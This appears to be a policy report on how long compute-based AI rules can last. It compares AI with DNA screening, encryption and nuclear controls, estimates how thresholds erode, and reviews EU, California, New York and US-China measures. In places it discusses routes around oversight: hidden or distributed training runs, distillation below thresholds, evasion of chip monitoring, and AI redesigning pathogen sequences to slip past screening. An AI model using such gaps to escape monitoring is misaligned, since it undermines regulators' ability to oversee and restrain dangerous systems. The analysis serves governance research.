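Biotechnology's main chokepoint is synthetic DNA, which companies make to order from the sequences researchers send them. Around 2000, a synthetic gene cost roughly ten dollars per base, the unit of the genetic code, and by the late 2010s it cost roughly ten cents. The price fell about 1.3-fold a year, much more slowly than the threefold yearly fall usually assumed for training compute. Companies can also now make longer sequences, and researchers have assembled whole viral and bacterial genomes from them.

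Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA and RNA an outstanding chokepoint because suppliers can examine each order. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes how companies like his do this. They compare the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

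Screening costs money, so suppliers that skip it may win customers from those that screen. Gammack therefore wants Congress to require it. He also warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it keeps its function but no longer resembles anything in the databases.

US policy on nucleic acid screening has changed direction several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) begins with voluntary guidance in 2010, which the government revised in 2023 and then made a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the resulting framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). A change to the old standard, due on October 13, 2026, would have had suppliers look for dangerous functions as well as familiar sequences. Less than two weeks before that deadline,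 Ram (2026) found in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance suppliers needed.

The replacement came on November 5. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays a report in *Science* that federally funded researchers must now buy synthetic DNA from government-approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen sequences of 50 base pairs or more. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but points out that someone could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them.

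The policy does not cover buyers without federal funding. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would require all gene synthesis providers to screen. NTI urges Congress to close the gap in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers might follow American rules to keep American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have started their own efforts.

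Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a supplier, so governments have to control the machines. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework asked manufacturers to build in software that checks each sequence before the machine makes it. The November policy covers only new machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones, so the machines that laboratories already own remain a gap, much like AI chips that companies have already sold.

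Verification of biological weapons agreements is weaker still. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme for about two decades afterwards. Biotechnology in 2026 therefore has a medium chokepoint score and a low verifiability score. New laws could raise the chokepoint score even while synthesis gets cheaper, as long as there are few enough suppliers to supervise.

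### How the encryption controls failed

Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Before the 1970s, the US Defense Department made and used encryption products, and hardly anyone else needed them. According to Vermeer, government-funded academics then invented public key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop the funding. It then warned a professional society that a conference on the subject could break arms export law.

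The agency had more success when it negotiated in public. In 1979, it began talks with universities, which later led to agreement that some research needed a security review, with limits. But for the next two decades, the government classified strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally could not sell it abroad unless the product provided a spare decryption key for the authorities.

Banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on encryption, and American companies lost sales to foreign competitors that faced no such limits. A National Academies report concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Court cases on free speech also weakened the controls, because encryption software is text that people can publish. The government lifted most of the restrictions within a few years.

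Vermeer thinks the controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but people with a strong reason to get it still could. To satisfy the law, software makers also built in weak "export-grade" options, and some of these caused security flaws long after the law had changed.

Open AI models resemble encryption programs because they can be copied for free and governments can't recall the copies. But an encryption program runs on any computer, while the best open models need hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory. Training one also takes far more equipment than writing an encryption program.

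### AI's marks by date

An equivalent history for AI has to separate three activities: training frontier models, reproducing a capability that someone first reached three years earlier, and running a model whose weights are public. The marks in the table are this report's own reading of the figures in earlier sections.

The table compares years by the number of H100s that would complete each run in 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed, even for years before that chip existed. The chokepoint mark is low if the necessary chips cost less than about $10 million, high if more than about $100 million, and medium in between. The verifiability mark is low if a run needs fewer than 1,000 H100s, because inspectors might not find them. It is medium if inspectors could probably find the site but not check what its chips were doing, and high if they could do both. These cut-offs are judgements, and moving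 them would change some marks.

| Activity | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 | 2029, if trends continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training at the frontier | **Chokepoint low:** GPT-3 took about $5 million of cloud compute. **Verifiability low:** about 100 H100s would be enough. | **Chokepoint high:** GPT-4 cost over $100 million, and US chip controls had begun. **Verifiability medium:** 6,500 H100s are hard to hide, but nobody could check their work. | **Chokepoint high, but medium for China:** Grok 4 would take 163,000 H100s, and Chinese companies own about a million. **Verifiability medium:** the sites are visible, but tools to check their work are still prototypes. | **Chokepoint high:** a run would take about 20 million H100s. **Verifiability medium:** it becomes high only if inspection tools mature. |
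| Reproducing a capability first reached three years earlier | **Chokepoint low:** the 2017 Transformer took one machine with eight chips. **Verifiability low:** one machine is easy to hide. | **Chokepoint low:** matching GPT-3 would take about four H100s. **Verifiability low:** they fit in an office. | **Chokepoint low:** matching GPT-4 would take about 240 H100s, worth $6 million. **Verifiability low:** inspectors could miss them. | **At 3x, both medium:** about 6,000 H100s. **At 10x, both low:** about 160 H100s. |
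| Running one copy of a released model | **Chokepoint low:** GPT-2 runs on one graphics card. **Verifiability low:** anyone can copy the file. | **Chokepoint low:** Llama 2 runs on a few chips. **Verifiability low:** inspectors can't count copies. | **Chokepoint low:** the largest open models fit on 16 H100s. **Verifiability low:** small clusters are hard to find. | **Both low:** the weights are already public, and hardware keeps getting cheaper. |

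The 2023 and 2026 figures for reproduction assume that the compute needed falls threefold a year. If it fell tenfold a year, matching GPT-4 in 2026 would take only about seven H100s, and the scores would still be low.

The rate matters much more for 2029. Grok 4, the largest known training run at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, represents the 2026 frontier here. After three years, the compute needed to match it would fall 27-fold at the slower rate and 1,000-fold at the faster one. The prices below start from $26,000 per H100 in 2025 and assume that performance per dollar keeps rising 49 percent a year.

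| Matching Grok 4 in 2029 | At 3x a year | At 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| H100s for 90 days | 6,000 | 160 |
| Price of equivalent chips | $32 million | $900,000 |
| Chokepoint mark | Medium | Low |
| Verifiability mark | Medium | Low |

If compute costs fell threefold, a government might still notice such a project, and most small companies could not afford it. If they fell tenfold, a small company could buy the chips, and inspectors would probably have trouble finding them.

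The medium marks could easily change. If a developer has secretly trained a model with five times as much compute as Grok 4, matching it at the slower rate would take 30,000 H100s, and the chokepoint mark would rise to high. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a fifth, matching Grok 4 would take only 1,200 H100s, worth about $6 million, and the mark would drop to low. The marks at tenfold stay low in both cases.

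The frontier row depends much more on spending than on algorithmic progress. Its 2029 figure assumes that leaders keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year, which would require extraordinary amounts of investment and electricity. If they slow down, matching the frontier will be easier than the table indicates. Distributed training could also lower the verifiability mark. For released models, faster algorithmic progress would let a more capable model fit on the same graphics card, but both marks are already low.

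At threefold, the reproduction row's marks rise from low in 2026 to medium in 2029. This doesn't contradict the erosion argument, because the row refers to a different capability at each date. Grok 4 took 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, so it is harder to match three years later.

GPT-4 illustrates the erosion. Training a model with its abilities took 6,500 H100s in 2023. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, training would take about 240 in 2026 and nine in 2029. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year instead, a single H100 could train such a model in about 14 hours by 2029. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to extend the tenfold rate over six years. Small runs may benefit less from new algorithms than large ones, and a model with GPT-4's breadth still has to store a lot of knowledge.

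### One profile or several

Each AI capability becomes easier to obtain after its discovery, and cheaper training, distillation and open weights all push AI towards the profile of biotechnology or software. If AI as a whole is moving that way from a nuclear-like profile, a high score for the frontier is temporary, and governments should prepare for AI that anyone can build.

The frontier row is the most serious evidence against this. Frontier training was cheap and easy to hide in 2020, but by 2026 it took enormous sites and billions of dollars' worth of chips. It became more like nuclear technology during those six years, while older capabilities became less like it. A single score for AI would have to average these opposite trends.

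Alternatively, AI's activities may be separating into different profiles. Vermeer writes that AI is "not a monolithic technology", and that its applications differ in their users, resource needs and risks. Frontier training would then keep a chokepoint score like that of nuclear technology, running one copy of a released model would score like software, and reproduction would fall between the two, depending on the rate of progress.

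Nuclear technology has split in a similar way. A small enrichment plant is easy to hide, but weapons tests and delivery systems are much easier to observe. Vermeer notes that governments therefore focus on those as well as on nuclear material. They could decide what to monitor without a single score for the whole technology.

Separate profiles also have a problem, because the activities feed into each other. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months, so a model at the frontier in January may have an open equivalent before the end of the year. An attacker will use whichever route is cheapest. If every frontier capability soon appears in a released model, the strong chokepoints and verifiability in the first row protect people only during the delay, and how dangerous AI is in the long run depends on the software-like row.

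This objection is strong for harms that need only one copy of a model, but it depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. If they stopped, others would have to reproduce each capability, and the middle row would matter again. Withholding weights could keep a capability at medium for some time if compute costs fell threefold a year, but not for long if they fell tenfold.

The objection is weaker for harms that require running many copies of an AI model, because cloud companies can check their customers, as DNA suppliers do. But a DNA order includes the sequence, while a request for chips does not show what the customer will run on them. Cloud companies would have to rely more on who the customer is, or inspect the work itself and risk exposing private data. Large-scale use of AI therefore fits the biotechnology profile only loosely.

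Scoring each AI activity separately fits the evidence better than giving AI as a whole one changing profile, as long as the scores also show how quickly a capability passes from one activity to the next. Chokepoints also depend on which harm a government wants to prevent. A person who uses a released model to design a pathogen still has to obtain DNA, so screening DNA orders can stop that person even when nobody can control the model. A cyberattack needs no comparable delivery from a supplier. Governments may therefore keep a biotechnology-like chokepoint against a model's use in making pathogens but have only software-like control over its use in cyberattacks.

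## How long compute-based rules can last

Most AI laws that use compute rely on a single threshold. But frontier training, reproduction and the use of released models have different chokepoint and verifiability scores, so one fixed threshold can't suit all three. How long a threshold stays useful depends on which of these activities lawmakers want to cover.

### The thresholds of late 2026

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. This threshold had not changed as of July 27, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Developers of models above it must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they have two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, but can argue that their model is an exception.

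California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Both states impose their fuller duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's amendments take effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

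| Law | Threshold | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The Commission must amend it "when necessary", with no fixed schedule |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | A state department recommends changes by January 1, 2027, and yearly after that |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | A state office may recommend changes in yearly reports from 2028 |

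The EU AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend its compute threshold. Both make a given capability cheaper, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But amendments must also make the threshold "reflect the state of the art". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets this as continuing to cover only the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it.

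California likewise wants its definition to cover models at the frontier. Its legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and left them to future legislation.

The EU has been slow to use its power to update the threshold. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. One group of experts recommends raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and reviewing it periodically.

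### Two opposite drifts

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. A developer who stays just below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could then train a model that would take 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today. Some very capable models, such as Kimi K2.5, already fall below the threshold.

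Larger training runs have the opposite effect. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within months. Cheaper chips also let smaller companies afford such runs. At the rental price used earlier for GPT-4, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP cost about $52 million in 2023. If rental prices fall in line with the 49 percent yearly gain in chips' performance per dollar, the same run costs about $16 million in 2026 and will cost about $5 million in 2029.

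The table shows how a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have to change over two years to keep serving each purpose, if frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year.

| Purpose of the threshold | 2026 | 2028, at 3x a year | 2028, at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover runs of the same size relative to the frontier | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Cover the same capability | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |

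At the slower rate, the two numbers differ by a factor of 225 after two years. Lawmakers could use two thresholds, one that rises and one that falls. The Commission says it may add thresholds as well as adjust the existing one.

Compute is also becoming a less reliable sign of capability. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker OpenAI model. A threshold between the two would cover the weaker model and miss the stronger one. Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5, about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, is below California's threshold. This is only one pair of models, and the largest runs have kept growing, so compute still helps regulators identify the leading developers, though it is less useful for ranking their models.

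Distillation creates another gap, because training the student model itself may take little compute. New York's original bill addressed this by also covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law has no such clause.

Regulators also depend on developers to report their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical means of checking the figures. The EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes two ways to estimate compute, from the hardware a developer used or from the size of the model, but both need data that the developer usually holds.

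### Three views of a threshold's purpose

Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and came out in July 2025. If the compute needed for its abilities falls by a factor of *r* each year, a new model could match it from below a threshold *T* after

*t* = ln(5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ *T*) ÷ ln *r* years

| Threshold | At 3x a year | At 10x a year | At 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 1.5 years (end of 2026) | 0.7 years (early 2026) | 0.4 years (late 2025) |
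| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3.6 years (early 2029) | 1.7 years (spring 2027) | 1.0 year (mid-2026) |

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, called compute thresholds short-sighted in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so nobody can choose a number that will reliably separate dangerous models from safe ones. Her argument is stronger if the compute needed to match a given model falls quickly. If it fell tenfold a year, developers could have matched Grok 4 with less compute than California's threshold within about six months of the law's enactment in September 2025. Yearly reviews might keep up with a threefold annual fall, if legislators acted on them. Her objection is weaker when a threshold only has to identify the companies with the largest training runs.

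Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend that narrower use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They would use a threshold as a first filter, to decide which models developers must report and evaluate. The evaluations would inform the choice of precautions. A false alarm makes a developer do some unnecessary reporting and testing, but a miss is more serious because no evaluation follows. A filter at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would miss only models well behind the frontier under slow erosion, but would miss models only months behind under fast erosion. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to update thresholds and combine them with other measures.

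Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, values controls because they give society time to adapt. She thinks a control can succeed even if the capability eventually spreads, provided that people have prepared by then. Slow erosion of a control could leave years to prepare, while fast erosion, or a company publishing its model's weights, could leave months. Defenders can repair some software within months, but passing laws and building medical stockpiles usually take longer.

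### Losses that governments can't reverse

Peter Barnett of MIRI wants governments to act before they know whether they will need to restrain AI. In *The Closing Window*, he lists fifteen ways they could lose the ability to restrain it and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Evasion of chip monitoring |
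| Thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods and heavier use of inference | Distributed training; failed limits on research | None |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate on its own | None | None |
| Politics | None | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Governments can reverse a decision to refuse inspections, but they can't undo the discovery of a better algorithm. Many of these losses also lead to others. According to Barnett, eight of the other fourteen, including untracked chips, algorithmic progress and a refusal of inspections, could directly cause someone to develop a catastrophically dangerous model. He defines such models broadly, including those that could help build a more dangerous successor or be modified to cause great harm.

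Barnett finds no clear warning before a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training exactly what a model will be able to do. He therefore recommends introducing some measures now, including location tracking in new chips, stricter action against smuggling, and continued controls on chipmaking equipment. Small buyers would mostly rent compute from cloud companies instead of owning chips, so that the hardware stays in a few large sites.

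These measures would not halt AI development, and Barnett expects them to impose relatively little burden. But a deadline that no one can see could justify precautions at any time, so his case depends on how small that burden is. A chip register would be fairly cheap. Restricting direct sales would be harder on universities and start-ups, and would give the cloud companies more power.

If compute-based rules erode slowly, governments have time to learn more before they choose stronger measures, though chips could still spread beyond their reach in the meantime. Faster erosion makes early action more urgent but less effective by itself. A chip register can't cover a dangerous capability for long if the cluster needed for it shrinks tenfold each year, so governments would have to slow the research as well.

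### Four responses to erosion

Lowering a threshold keeps the same capability covered by the law. At a threefold reduction each year, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about four years. At the prices above, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would then cost about $300,000, so the rule would cover many small companies and university groups. The main objection is that small runs would still be hard to find, so the lower threshold would add paperwork for honest developers without much changing the chance of discovering a hidden run.

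Laws could use capability as the trigger instead. The EU can already classify a model as posing systemic risk after technical evaluations, even if its training compute was below the threshold. The Commission can also consider the model's number of users, scalability and access to tools. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. This measure would help with harms that grow with the number of users, such as bias, but it could miss a little-used model that helps one person make a weapon.

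Capability tests need expert staff and come after at least part of the training. Barnett also warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the EU gained powers to demand access to frontier models in August 2026. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the main US testing agency's annual budget at $15 million and its British counterpart's at almost $90 million.

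Company size is easier to check because accountants already measure revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York replaced its compute-spending test for large developers with a revenue test. The change reduces the burden on small companies, but a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. In California and New York, the revenue test applies only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so it narrows the group with the heaviest duties without bringing in anyone who trains below that threshold.

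Compute-based rules weaken as research makes dangerous models cheaper to build, so governments could limit the research itself. Barnett thinks they would probably need some limits of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Officials could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. The limits could also prevent useful discoveries, since a method that makes a dangerous model cheaper may do the same for a medical one. The main objection is that they would be hard to enforce. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments would have trouble proving to each other that they had no secret programmes. If AI systems could do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers would achieve much less.

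The remaining response is to accept that capabilities will spread and build defences first. Heim and Pilz want the leading developers to warn governments about new dangers and invest in defensive tools before others catch up. This requires early access to developers' test results and money for protection against attacks that perhaps nobody has seen yet. It fails for capabilities where attack is much easier than defence. For those, Heim and Pilz suggest that governments prepare ways to delay the spread, including tighter control of compute.

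Of these responses, only defences remain useful after compute control fails. The others can give defenders more time, so a government that fears a particular capability has reason to combine them with defences.

### Building time and holding time

International rules for nuclear technology took a long time to build. The International Atomic Energy Agency began 12 years after the first bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature after 23. The compute needed for a dangerous AI capability could fall a long way in that time.

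Some tools for checking AI agreements are also years away. On-chip meters would count the operations each chip performs, so inspectors would not need to trust a developer's figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus four years to install widely enough.

The margin is the compute a capability needs, divided by the most compute someone could use without detection. The table shows how large the margin must be when work on the rules starts for them to still cover the capability when they are ready.

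| Building time | Margin needed at 3x a year | Margin needed at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years (on-chip meters, fast case) | 420-fold | 320,000-fold |
| 8 years (on-chip meters, slow case) | 6,600-fold | 100 million-fold |
| 12 years (as for the nuclear agency) | 530,000-fold | 1 trillion-fold |

A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP uses about 2,000 times as much compute as the 16-chip cluster in the earlier example could supply. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, on-chip meters could arrive in time if development goes well, but not in the slow case. If it falls tenfold a year, they would be years late. An agreement that took as long to set up as the nuclear agency did would be too late at either rate, unless it also slowed algorithmic progress.

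Governments can act before the best tools are ready, however. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing. In cooperative settings, classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from chip and network readings. H100s already contain counters that track their operations, but their owners can access these through the chip's firmware, which makes them a poor basis for agreements between rival states. A domestic rule for cooperating companies could therefore start much sooner than a treaty.

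The nuclear dates may also be a poor guide to how fast governments can act on AI. Cold War politics slowed the early negotiations, and a serious AI incident could speed up new ones. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union later accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But those governments were counting missiles and warheads, and better algorithms did not reduce the number of warheads needed for an attack.

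### Proposals since July 2026

Most recent proposals concern company evaluations, supply chains and warnings about incidents. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Evaluators could help regulators judge capability directly, but only at companies that let them in.

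American technology companies also signed a White House accord that month. Lee and Hedlin note that the accord commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems but doesn't require them to notify regulators or set deadlines for doing so. They also expect binding, verifiable agreements between the United States and China to take a long time.

The United States and China agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, and planned to meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these steps as confidence-building measures because they include no way to verify or enforce them.

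In mid-November, the emergency channel was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use their next talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. The United States and nine partners had signed a declaration committing them to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The declaration could strengthen the chokepoint without making verification easier.

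After the November summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement, and that Trump had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". None of these measures would yet let one government check another's training runs, but they could help with verification later, since governments that exchange warnings and test methods may find inspections easier to negotiate.

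### Permanent control and pointless control

Comparing scores at a single point in time can lead lawmakers to treat compute control as permanent. In 2023, frontier AI deserved a high chokepoint score, and a fixed compute threshold seemed a reasonable way to use that chokepoint. But by April 2026, the EU's threshold reflected technology that was two and a half years old, and enforcement had not yet begun. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would have fallen about 16-fold in that time. US officials had a similar problem with their MTOPS limits in the 1990s.

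Compute controls can be worthwhile even though they won't last. A few hundred H100s may now be enough to reproduce GPT-4's abilities, but matching the frontier takes far more. Even for a single capability, a temporary control can be worthwhile if it gives defenders enough time to prepare. A control that delays attackers by two years is enough if defenders need 18 months, even though it will fail in the third year, but not if they need five years.

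Lawmakers could avoid both errors by giving each threshold an expected lifetime. They would state which capability they want to cover, how much compute it first required, and how fast they expect that amount to fall. If the compute needed for Grok 4's abilities falls threefold a year, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP stops covering those abilities around the time New York's law takes effect. If it falls tenfold a year, coverage ended months ago. A threshold meant only to identify the largest developers has no such end date, but it has to rise as their training runs grow.
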